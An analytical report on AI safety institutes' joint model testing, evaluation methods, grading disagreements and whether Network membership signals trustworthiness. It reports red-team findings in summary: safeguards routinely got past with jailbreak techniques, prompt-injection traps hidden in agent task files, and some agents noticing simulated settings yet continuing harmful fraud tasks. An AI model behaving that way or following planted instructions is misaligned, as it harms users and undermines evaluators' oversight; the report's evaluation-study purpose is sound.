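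The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of the same model together before its release on 22 October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. Anthropic received the findings before the launch. The institutes published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, in November.

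The two institutes ran different tests in their joint evaluation. The US institute used 40 public cyber challenges, of which the upgraded model solved 32.5%, one challenge fewer than the best of the older models, which solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On those at "apprentice" level, the upgraded model solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best of the other models. Someone who saw only the US results would have found no sign of the modest improvement that the UK results might suggest, though the differences in both sets of results may be within the margin of error.

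The safeguard results agreed much better. The American testers used publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards, the British testers added some of their own, and both usually succeeded. This is stronger evidence than one team running the same method twice, because a fault in one set of tricks can't explain both results. The institutes got the benefit Thurnherr attributes to useful duplication with just two teams.

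The institutes were selective about what they made public. The biology section contains only American findings, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own at that time. It may well have shown them to the Americans and to Anthropic, but outside readers, including most of the Network's members, could see only half of the biology work.

The two institutes ran a second joint test in December, on OpenAI's o1, which came out on the 5th. They again examined the model before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

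That same autumn, the British and American institutes joined Singapore's for the Network's first pilot test. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the test used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. The British and American institutes thus examined unreleased models with each other but used a public one when they worked through the Network.

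### Two institutes with separate agreements

Britain and the United States renewed their partnership in September 2025 as part of a wider technology agreement. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments agreed to work towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff between the institutes. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the clause on the institutes does not promise a joint test, though improving their understanding of advanced models could involve one.

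The American institute meanwhile announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

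By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the model itself could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the US government can take part.

This depth of access makes the results more useful to the US government but harder to share. Even a close ally may not be able to see a finding from a classified test until an official clears it. The announcement mentions several kinds of American evaluator but no foreign partner, whereas in 2024 the US institute said from the start that it would work with the British one. CAISI may still share information with UK AISI in private, but its public emphasis has moved to national security and American agencies.

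Microsoft reached agreements with both institutes in May 2026. The company wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with each of them to test its frontier models and assess safeguards. With the US institute, it plans to develop shared data and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Its research with the UK institute is to cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the UK programme similarly but doesn't mention access before release.

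In this round of agreements, the official announcements show only Microsoft agreeing to give its models to both institutes. The Google and xAI agreements of May 2026 were with CAISI, and Google DeepMind had made a separate arrangement with Britain the previous December. Press coverage made the agreements look more uniform. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* opened by reporting that all three companies would give their models to both institutes.

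In 2026, each institute usually seems to deal with developers separately, and none of that year's announcements describes a joint test like the two in late 2024. Working separately lets each institute choose its own methods, and a dispute with one government needn't stop the other's work. But two institutes that test the same model separately may not notice that their results conflict, and a developer can more easily grant access to one and refuse the other.

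Microsoft also intends to work with other countries' institutes and to help develop testing methods through the Network, but it didn't promise to share its unreleased models with the Network. So even a company that supports all three channels seems to use them for different things.

### Why the whole Network doesn't get early access

Thurnherr puts access to unreleased models in the most restricted class, together with results from tests that finish before release. The main worries are that valuable information could reach a developer's competitors or a rival government, and that the developer would then trust its own country's institute less. Adan and colleagues are similarly cautious about methods for testing national security risks, which they think might be best kept to institutes that already share intelligence and have secure systems.

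Time is another difficulty. The two institutes that jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet said they had access for a limited period, and they warned that their findings were preliminary. Ten teams couldn't all do thorough work in the same few weeks without a lot of help from the developer. In 2024 the second team provided a useful check on the first, but a tenth would probably add much less unless it brought something unusual, such as knowledge of a language the others lacked.

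The other members would then have to rely on results they couldn't check. Adan and colleagues thought these members could stay well informed if the institutes with access shared some of their findings. That is reasonable for general lessons about risk, but it works less well when a member wants to know whether a particular model is safe for its own hospitals, because the institute that tested it may have promised the developer not to share the results.

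Adan and colleagues suggested that a more developed Network could partly solve this problem with a clearing house for information and secure procedures for passing on technical details. They gave the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which helps national financial intelligence units exchange information securely. Members could then send a sensitive result to the partners who needed it without giving everybody the model. The Network doesn't appear to have set this up, and developers would still have to agree to their information being shared through it.

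## What joint tests show about the members

A member that can't examine a model itself has to rely on another institute's results. The joint testing exercises are the best public evidence on whether that would be wise, because several institutes worked on the same models. The Network ran the first exercise in late 2024 and two more in February and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records every member's part in them and reports that the Network had published no others by October 2026.

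### The three exercises

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Material | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Benchmark scores |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | An AI judge, then people |
| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Singapore | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two AI judges and people |
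| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | Whether the agent found a hidden string |

The pilot covered academic knowledge, ability in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination (making things up when the answer should come from a supplied text), according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The US institute ran the language test, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But NIST called the pilot a proof of concept, meant to explore methods more than to produce new findings about safety. The same is true of the later two exercises, so readers can learn at least as much from them about the testers as about the models.

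In the second exercise, Britain led the strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore and Japan led the one on languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Most of the prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. On average, people who knew each language judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. Privacy was an exception, since both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

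The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden malicious instruction or a list of tweets to post that included a password. Human graders passed one model on 46% of tasks on average and the other on 23%.

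These figures look far worse than those from February, partly because a pass was harder to get. An agent could fail a harmless job by refusing it or by doing it badly. In English, about 30% of the harmless jobs failed in execution, so some of the low scores reflect mistakes in doing the work. In the cybersecurity strand, the stronger model solved roughly two-thirds of an easier set of 79 challenges and a tenth of a harder set of 40.

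### Who did the work

Membership of the Network is a poor guide to how much of this work a government did. The table uses the roles that Adan and colleagues took from the published reports.

| Member | Pilot | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| United States | Led, ran tests | Commented on cyber analysis | Absent |
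| Japan | Not named | Co-led, ran own tests | Graded and analysed answers |
| Australia | Not named | Ran own tests | Ran own tests |
| France | Not named | Supplied a cyber benchmark, graded answers | Wrote new tasks, ran own tests |
| South Korea | Not named | Graded and analysed answers | Ran own tests |
| European Union | Not named | Commented on cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | Not named | Translated, graded and analysed answers | Translated, graded and analysed answers |
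| Kenya | Not named | Graded and analysed answers | Wrote new tasks, graded and analysed answers |

Three members took a substantial part in the pilot, eight in the second exercise and nine in the third, if translating, grading and analysing count as substantial. If only running models counts, the numbers are three, four and six. Only Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises.

Canada and Kenya have no recorded run in any exercise. Canada is rich and has an established institute, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. It may have preferred to contribute its speakers of Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The records also have gaps, since the lead institutes probably described their own work more fully than their partners', and the pilot's report mentions "input" from other members without naming them.

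Kenya has no known institute, but the exercises suggest that it had a working team by 2025, whatever its legal status. Both of the later reports credit staff of a "Kenya AISI". Adan and colleagues say that it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, though no publicly documented computing resources of its own. For the third exercise, it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore then ran and graded using its own framework.

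Adan and colleagues object to this division of work. They argue that a member which supplies tasks and translations but never runs a model can't evaluate anything on its own terms, and they want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand. For a partner deciding whom to rely on, Kenya's record is good evidence that its staff can write a test and judge an answer in Kiswahili, but it provides no evidence either way on whether they could run an evaluation from start to finish.

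### How two competent institutes get different scores

Suppose the Canadian and Korean institutes each test the same model for its hacking skill and its willingness to help criminals. Even if both teams are careful and honest, differences that affect their results can arise before the model answers any questions.

Adapting a test for another language or country can change what it measures. When Singapore's team put the prompts into Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a harmless-sounding request to "copy" it. Canada's graders noticed that a prompt about using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* without permission tested nothing under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there. Models also replied in the wrong language. One answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score partly measures its performance in English. For tests of agents,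 translators also have to decide how much of the computer code to translate. If they change a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail.

The teams may word their prompts differently. In the cybersecurity strand, the stronger model's success rate on the easier challenges fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the prompt asked for more explicit reasoning. The weaker model's rate fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt included a worked example. These drops could be noise, because prompts had no significant effect in a statistical model covering all the variations.

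Sampling settings had a clearer effect. "Temperature" controls how random a model's choice of words is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the stronger model tried more than twice as many different commands on the easier challenges, but its average score fell by about 39%. Most of the drop seems to have come at the top of the range. Temperature hardly affected the weaker model, and Seah and colleagues suspect that this was because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature and still have run the model differently. In the strand on leaks and fraud, South Korea varied temperature between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference in how safely the agent behaved.

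When testers took away the agents' tool for running Python, a programming language, the agents usually found another way to run it. But on the easier challenges, this took the stronger model 13 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and the weaker one 120 times as many. An institute with a tight token limit might have stopped them before they succeeded.

The test environment can also be faulty. The instructions for one challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of possible faults in the test machines in 40% of the weaker model's failed runs and 13% of the stronger model's. Both models would probably score higher on hacking if these faults were fixed. The fraud tasks were unrealistic enough that a few agents noticed their surroundings were simulated, and some carried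 on with the harmful task while warning against doing it in real life.

The number of attempts matters because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Each model had ten tries at every hacking challenge. On 39 of the 79 easier challenges, the stronger model succeeded in some tries and failed in others, and the weaker model did so on 45. If a model solves a challenge three times in ten, an institute that averages its attempts will record 30%, one that checks whether the model ever succeeded will record a success, and one that tries only once will probably record a failure. None of these methods is wrong, but an institute worried about an attacker who keeps trying should prefer the second.

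Although the stronger model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder challenges, doubling the limit to 5 million barely improved its score because it had mostly been repeating itself. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that tests with small token budgets can understate the danger of cyberattacks. That warning probably applies better to newer models, which may make more use of the extra attempts that a larger budget allows.

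Finally, hacking challenges are easy to grade, since the agent either finds the hidden string or doesn't, but deciding whether an answer helps a criminal takes judgement. Disagreement in the exercises was greatest on these decisions. In February, the AI judge differed from the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and the rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. In July, when the judges had to follow everything an agent did, they differed from people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

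People disagree too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed significantly about the same answers, and some changed their minds when they looked again. In one case, the French and English graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

### One set of Japanese answers, graded twice

The effect of grading is easiest to see in the Japanese results, because everything else stayed the same. One of the two models answered 400 prompts in Japanese about crime, privacy and copyright. The AI judge marked 41 of the answers unacceptable. Japanese graders marked 81 unacceptable, including all 41 of those. An institute would have published a failure rate of about 10% if it relied on the AI judge and about 20% if it used human graders.

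For the other model, the judge found 11 unacceptable answers and the graders found 30. Both methods therefore rank the models in the same order, so either is enough for a reader who only wants to know which is safer. But comparisons can mislead when two institutions use different methods. If one had tested the first model with the judge and another had tested the second with human graders, their failure rates would have been 10% and 7.5%. A reader would think the models were almost equally safe, although the human graders put them nearly 13 percentage points apart.

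Vij and colleagues found that the judge's most common mistake was to pass an answer because it included a warning. For example, a model would say that something was illegal, then explain how to do it. The human figures are also imperfect, because the Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, so the real gap could be larger. In July the organisers kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet.

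An AI judge's errors don't always go in the same direction, so partners can't correct for them by simply doubling the failure rate. In Japanese, the judge correctly labelled only 67 of the first model's 152 refusals, while Kenya's graders reported that it counted far more refusals in Kiswahili than they did. In July, both judges were more lenient than people in most languages and stricter in Mandarin. A partner needs to know how the judge performed in the particular language and task, which requires someone to grade a sample by hand.

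### How far the institutes checked one another

Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages in the second exercise and sent the answers to its partners for grading. The partners were mostly checking Singapore's grading, and they trusted it to have run the models properly. Japan and Australia repeated the tests themselves in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeats come closest to showing whether one institute can reproduce another's result, but Vij and colleagues don't present the two sets of scores side by side in their findings.

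The third exercise included somewhat more checking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups matched, then divided the variations among themselves. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English answers. The institutes also used a version of the harder hacking benchmark that CAISI had written, even though the United States wasn't taking part.

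These joint tests are decent evidence that the institutes can follow a common method and accept one another's corrections, but weaker evidence that the London institute would get the same result as the one in Seoul. To establish that, two institutes would have to test the same model separately from the same written instructions, without seeing each other's scores, and then publish both sets of scores. Laboratories in some other fields go through formal peer assessment for much the same reason.

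The reports also disclose their own faults, including the misnamed file and the Japanese graders' view of the judge's verdicts. Most results in the language strands come from a single run, and Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. This candour counts in the institutes' favour, though it did them little harm, since the exercises were meant to find faults in the methods.

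### The Network's guidance

The best-practice document that the Network completed in July 2026 deals with many of these problems. It is meant mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. According to AISI, it covers four things that they should do:

- define what the evaluation is for, and choose benchmarks that suit the purpose;
- make results comparable, both in how the model produces its answers (such as the sampling settings) and in how testers score them;
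- keep refining their attempts to bring out the model's abilities, at a level that fits the purpose;
- keep proper logs, track results and look for common bugs.

An evaluator who followed all of this guidance would probably have caught the misnamed file and would have reported the temperature. The guidance can't make two institutes choose the same settings. It mainly helps a partner because well-documented results are easier to check, and differences between them are easier to explain.

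The document builds on earlier work, most notably NIST guidance. In February NIST had said the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The United States has thus kept a good deal of influence over the Network's methods, even though it was absent from the last joint test.

Alongside the guidance, three institutes published papers on questions the members had left open in February. Singapore's paper, on testing whole AI systems, recommends that evaluators identify the relevant risks, build realistic test environments and representative datasets, and measure how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Its grading method combines fixed rules, AI judges and people. Checking the process as well as the result fits what happened in the third exercise, where an agent's reasoning could be unsafe even when nothing harmful came of it.

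The Canadian paper argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for sensitive details such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons and new ways round a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help an attacker, and later models might learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test. The exception is sensible, but it makes the tests where a mistake would be most dangerous harder for outsiders to check. A partner without access to the questions has to rely on the institute's word.

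France's paper on working with limited money and time adds that evaluators should report the limits of their work along with the results. A small institute that runs a quick test and says so is more useful to its partners than one that presents the same test as thorough.

### What the exercises leave untested

None of the exercises required much secrecy. The pilot and the second exercise used models whose weights anyone could download, and much of the test material came from public benchmarks. In the July fraud tasks, the agents' tools were fake, so the agents could not affect the real world. These were good choices for a first collaboration, and they allowed members with very different levels of security to take part. But the exercises therefore don't show how an institute would protect an unreleased model or a list of questions about nerve agents.

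The exercises did little to test the institutes' independence from developers. France's graders assessed French answers from Mistral Large, which a French company makes. There is no sign that they went easy on it, but the published results don't identify which score belongs to which model, so Mistral AI had little reason to press for a better grade and outsiders can't check for favouritism. The July report withholds the models' names altogether. Anonymity probably made it easier for the nine participating members to agree on a report.

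Independence from government is even harder to test through joint exercises. Ministers had no obvious reason to interfere with a study of how well an AI judge reads Telugu. In June 2026, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Such an order has nothing to do with the quality of testing, so an institute with an excellent record in joint exercises could still receive one.

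As far as the public reports show, no institute has also had to defend a result from these exercises against somebody powerful. The institutes found weak safeguards in unidentified models and offered the findings as feedback to developers in general. An institute would face a harder case if it found that a model from its own country was dangerous, the company disputed the finding, and the government preferred to wait. Behaving well would then mean telling its partners promptly, which no member has yet had to do in a joint test.

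## When membership is good evidence of trustworthiness

Nobody knows how a member would behave under that kind of pressure, but its partners have to decide in advance how far to rely on it. Asking whether an institute is "trustworthy" won't help them much, because the word covers at least four questions:

- Is the institute competent? It should be able to run a test, notice when the test is broken and get a result that another team could reproduce.
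- Will it keep secrets? It may hold an unreleased model, a developer's trade secrets or a list of questions about nerve agents.
- Is it independent? It should report the result it got, even if a developer or a minister would have preferred another.
- Will its government keep cooperating? An institute can share only what its government allows, and governments change their minds and lose elections.

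The answers can differ a lot for the same country. CAISI has skilled staff and tests models in classified settings, so a partner might rate it highly on competence and secrecy. But in 2026 the US administration removed CAISI's head after four days and stopped it from publishing its assessments, which are bad signs for independence. That September, the administration also asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, which is a bad sign for cooperation.

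Independence is hard to judge even for one institute. In 2024 CSIS described the institutes as free of the financial self-interest that makes people doubt companies' own safety work. Shortly before the Network's launch, Adan and colleagues noted that some critics already thought the institutes were too close to AI companies. Both could be right, because an institute has no product to sell but has a reason not to upset developers if it relies on them for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, so its dependence on developers' goodwill has evidently not stopped it from looking for problems.

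### Who relies on membership

A government that wants to test models with another government needs good answers to all four questions. A developer probably cares most about secrecy, and then about competence, since a false alarm could delay a launch. A hospital buying an AI system needs the testers to be competent and independent, but it has no secrets at stake in the test.

There is little direct evidence that governments, developers or buyers treat membership in the Network as enough evidence that a member is trustworthy. Governments seem to rely more on older relationships, as Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany suggest. No developer is known to have given an institute access to a model because the institute belongs to the Network, and there doesn't seem to be a documented case of a buyer choosing an AI product because of the Network.

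The clearest examples of inferring from membership that a country has an institute, or soon will, come from people who write about the institutes. CSIS took the membership of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that these countries would soon have institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that bodies like UK AISI exist in ten other countries, linking to the British government's announcement of the Seoul agreement. But governments could sign that agreement without having an institute, and Germany, which signed, was still planning one when it later made its agreement with Britain. The mistake is easy to make, and it is a minor one in an article about something else.

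Research on government debt suggests that outsiders judge countries by the groups they join. Lenders can't observe whether a government will be willing to repay, so they look for clues. In *The Company You Keep in Comparative Perspective*, Gray (2013) argues that investors' view of a country depends on the quality of the countries it forms ties with. A summary of her research, *Reputations and International Organizations in Financial Markets*, adds that the reputation of the other members matters more than the design of the agreement or the material benefits it brings.

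If people judge AI institutes in the same way, they will read too much into membership despite the cautious wording of the Network's mission statement. They will think better of a country because Britain and Japan are also members. There is some reason for this, since governments with good reputations have something to lose by admitting a bad partner, but it assumes that those governments checked the country before admitting it.

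### Why some credentials are informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out when a credential should persuade people who can't check for themselves. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses the example of hiring, where an employer can't tell from an interview how productive an applicant will be. A degree can help only if productive people find it easier to get. Spence later told Big Think that in markets generally, a signal works if sellers of good products can send it more cheaply than sellers of bad ones.

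Suppose that a job for graduates is worth £20,000 more than other work. A degree costs an able student £10,000 in fees and effort, and a weaker student £30,000 because of the extra years and resits. Only able students gain from the degree, so only they get it, and employers are right to prefer graduates even if the course taught them nothing useful. If the degree instead cost everybody £10,000, both groups would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. If it cost everybody £30,000, nobody would get it. A credential therefore needs to be harder for the wrong people to get, not just expensive for everyone.

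Economists call the informative outcome "separating" and the uninformative one "pooling". *The Company States Keep*, Gray's book on international economic organisations, uses this distinction to examine why investors react differently to different groups of countries.

Membership in the Network looks closer to pooling, in which trustworthy and untrustworthy institutes make the same choice and so can't be told apart by it. A member has to send people to meetings and agree to statements full of phrases such as "as appropriate". An institute that leaks secrets or whose minister edits its reports can do this about as easily as a careful one.

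Network membership differs from the degree in Spence's example in an important way, because students choose to get a degree, whereas the US government announced who would be in the Network. An invitation can reflect what the host knows, and the US government certainly knew more than the public about how its allies handle secrets. That would make membership more informative than you would expect from how little it requires of members. But Germany and Italy are also close allies, and neither got its own seat, so trust can't have been the only criterion.

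Some things members do fit Spence's condition much better than membership itself. Running models in a joint exercise is fairly easy for an institute with a working test team and nearly impossible for one without. The record of who ran tests is therefore better evidence of competence than the list of members.

### The argument in numbers

The strength of a credential depends on how often sound institutes have it compared with unsound ones. "Sound" can refer to any one of the four questions, such as whether an institute keeps secrets. The calculation is easiest with odds. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a 50% chance that an institute is sound. When an observer learns that it has the credential, the rule is:

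new odds = old odds × (share of sound institutes with the credential ÷ share of unsound institutes with it)

The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Credential | Sound institutes that have it | Unsound institutes that have it | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated to soundness | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| A loose membership | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
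| A demanding audit | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |

If there are 100 sound institutes and 100 unsound ones, 60 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones are members. That makes 60 of the 90 members sound, or 67%. Ninety sound institutes and 15 unsound ones pass the audit, so 90 of the 105 that pass are sound, or 86%.

An exclusive credential can still be weak evidence, because only the ratio between the two membership rates matters. If 6% of sound institutes and 3% of unsound ones were members, membership would be ten times as rare but would raise confidence to the same 67%. The Network's small size of ten members is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its members are trustworthy.

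The effect of membership also depends on how much someone trusted the institute beforehand. Someone who began with 20% confidence in it would reach 33% after learning of its membership and 60% after learning that it had passed the audit. Someone who began at 80% would reach 89% after learning of its membership. Close allies often start with high confidence, so a seat in the Network should change their opinion of each other only slightly. It could matter more to a stranger, but strangers are also the least able to tell how the members got in.

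If Britain signs memoranda with the same longstanding partners it meets in the Network, a memorandum with Britain adds very little to the evidence from an institute's membership. Treating the two as independent would count the same evidence twice. For example, if each has a likelihood ratio of 2, an observer who starts at 50% and multiplies the ratios would arrive at 80%, which is too high.

Nobody has the data to calculate the Network's real ratio. It is probably above 1 for competence, because nine of the ten members did substantial work in the third joint exercise, which would have been difficult for an institute with no capable staff. The ratio may be close to 1 for secrecy, since neither admission nor the joint exercises seem to have tested secrecy.

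### How membership can mislead

Governments may have been admitted for a quality other than the one the observer cares about. The Network has never published an admission rule, and the founders seem to have started from a group of governments that already met regularly. If they chose partners who were easy to work with, membership is reasonable evidence that a government will cooperate but poor evidence that its institute can test a model.

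The member may also have changed since the list was drawn up in September 2024. The American institute has since had two new names and a different mission. Change can also be for the better, as in Australia, which had no institute when it joined. Even a good audit goes out of date. Suppose that one in ten sound institutes becomes unsound each year and none recovers. After five years, the 86% confidence from the audit would fall to about 51%, close to its level before the audit. Real institutes are more likely to change suddenly, after an election or the departure of a few experts, so partners should reassess them after such events.

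People may carry trust over from one question to another. An institute that publishes careful reports looks like a safe place to send an unreleased model, but the reports provide no evidence about its computer security. Even strong evidence on each question leaves a fair amount of doubt overall. If an institute had an 86% chance of being sound on each of the four questions, and the four were independent, it would have only a 55% chance of being sound on all of them. The real figure is probably higher, because a well-run organisation tends to do several things well. But some qualities may conflict. Close ties to an intelligence agency could make an institute better at keeping secrets and less free to publish what it finds.

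Sound outsiders may suffer for no good reason. In the loose-membership example, 40 sound institutes and 70 unsound ones are outside, so an outsider has a 36% chance of being sound. But this reasoning only works if outsiders had the same opportunity to join. The Network has no known application procedure, and there is no public record of whether India ever asked to join. Universities and private testing firms can't be members, so their absence from the list is almost no evidence against them.

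If membership became valuable, governments might found institutes just to join, which would make membership weaker evidence of trustworthiness. If renaming an existing office were enough to qualify, for example, the share of unsound institutes that are members might rise from 30% to 50%, and confidence that a member is sound would fall from 67% to 55%. There is no sign that any government has done this, but the Network has admitted nobody since 2024, so governments have had little reason to try.

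Finally, buyers may mistake a member's test for approval of a product. CSIS suggested that developers could tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests, much as car makers advertise the US government's five-star crash ratings. This could give developers a reason to compete on safety. But a developer can change a model or its safeguards a week after the test, whereas a car stays the same after it leaves the factory. The Network's members also haven't agreed on what score would count as a pass. Membership is even weaker evidence about a product than a test is, because an institute can belong to the Network without having tested the model that a hospital wants to buy.

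Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a more careful approach. UK AISI would help set requirements for private firms that test AI, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, would certify the firms that met them. The certificate would be a mark of quality for the testing firm. Some buyers would still misread it as approval of whatever the firm had tested, but UKAS would at least have checked the firm itself.

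### The Common Criteria: checking the checkers

Governments have faced a similar problem with ordinary security products, such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory in one country tests the product, and a buyer in another has to decide whether to believe the result. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement deals with this by checking the national bodies that issue certificates. According to the Common Criteria website, it aims to let buyers use a certified product without evaluating it again, and to save companies from paying for the same evaluation twice.

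The arrangement has two classes of participant: "authorising" participants issue certificates that all the others recognise, while "consuming" participants only recognise them. The Common Criteria membership page lists 18 countries in each class. Seven of the Network's nine countries are authorising participants, Britain is a consuming one and Kenya is in neither class. Germany, Italy and India issue certificates, although none of them has its own seat in the Network. Testing a firewall takes different skills from testing an AI model, but these examples are a reason not to assume that countries outside the Network can't run a credible testing scheme.

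A country can't issue recognised certificates just by signing the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The arrangement's *Management Committee Operating Procedures* (2004) describes a "shadow certification", in which a visiting team examines the applicant's certification scheme. The team reads the scheme's documents to learn its policies and procedures. It then visits for two weeks to judge the scheme's technical competence, and reviews at least two of its evaluations. The people who certified those products should be available for interview.

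An incompetent scheme would find this test harder to pass, as Spence's argument requires, but the visiting team sees only a small sample of evaluations. If a fifth of a scheme's evaluations contained serious errors and the team picked two at random, there would be a 64% chance that both were sound. In practice, the participants involved agree on which evaluations the team will see, so the sample isn't random, and an applicant would prefer to show its best work. The team should find some of what the sample misses through the documents and interviews.

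Later checks are called "voluntary periodic assessments", though the website refers to participants "scheduled" to undergo one. Certificates also expire. Since June 2019, the arrangement has archived them five years after issue, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

Since 2014, participants have had to recognise a certificate only if the evaluation followed requirements they developed together, or if it used one of the two lowest of the seven assurance levels. A country that wants a deeper evaluation can require its own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that certification is not an endorsement or a warranty of the product, by the Canadian agency behind it or by any organisation that recognises the certificate. It still recommends certified products, because they reduce risk. An AI safety institute could usefully attach a similar warning to its results.

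A participant's class can also change. In 2019 Britain stopped issuing certificates because its National Cyber Security Centre saw little demand and no longer thought the scheme was a good use of its resources. New Zealand gave up its authorising status two years later. As far as the announcements show, neither had failed an assessment. So even here, it could be a mistake to treat the class as a general grade, since the British centre is highly capable and just no longer offers this service.

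The arrangement's checks are good evidence of competence, and its use of licensed, independent laboratories helps with independence. But these examples also show that the checks don't ensure a member will stay committed, since Britain still decided to prioritize other work.

### Measurement institutes

National measurement institutes have gone further, because they recognise particular abilities and not whole institutes. These bodies keep their countries' standards for mass, length, time and so on. Under an arrangement that dates from 1999, they accept one another's measurements. By 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, and CIPM is the committee that set up the arrangement.)

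An institute makes a specific claim, such as that it can measure a one-kilogram weight to within a stated uncertainty. As BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) explains, the evidence comes mainly from comparisons in which several institutes make the same kind of measurement. Experts from the institute's own region review the claim, then experts from other regions do, and if they approve it, it goes into a public database. The institute must also have a system for controlling the quality of its work, which its peers review in full at least every five years.

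BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) also sets out what happens when a comparison contradicts an institute's published claim. The institute can increase its stated uncertainty, fix the cause within six months, withdraw the claim temporarily or delete it. A claim that stays withdrawn for five years is permanently deleted. An institute can refuse a visit from reviewers, but if the two sides can't agree on a visit within a year, it must withdraw the claim in question.

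An institute may have an excellent record in measuring time but no recognised ability in chemistry, and a customer can look up what it is recognised for. This makes it much harder to trust an institute in one subject because of its record in another.

### What the Network could adopt

The Network has very few of these features.

| Feature | Common Criteria | Measurement institutes | The Network |
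|---|---|---|---|
| Check before recognition | Document review and a two-week visit | Two rounds of expert review for each claim | None published |
| Later checks | Periodic assessments | Full quality review at least every five years | None known |
| Stated scope | Limited kinds of certificate, valid for five years | A public entry for each ability | A list of members |
| Loss of status | Participants can move to the consuming class | Institutes withdraw or delete claims | No known procedure |
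| Duty to accept others' results | Yes, within limits | Yes, for published claims | None |

As the last row shows, members don't have to accept one another's test results, so they have had less need to inspect one another. This partly excuses the gaps in the other rows, which matter mostly when outsiders treat the Network as a recognition scheme, or if the members decide to make it one.

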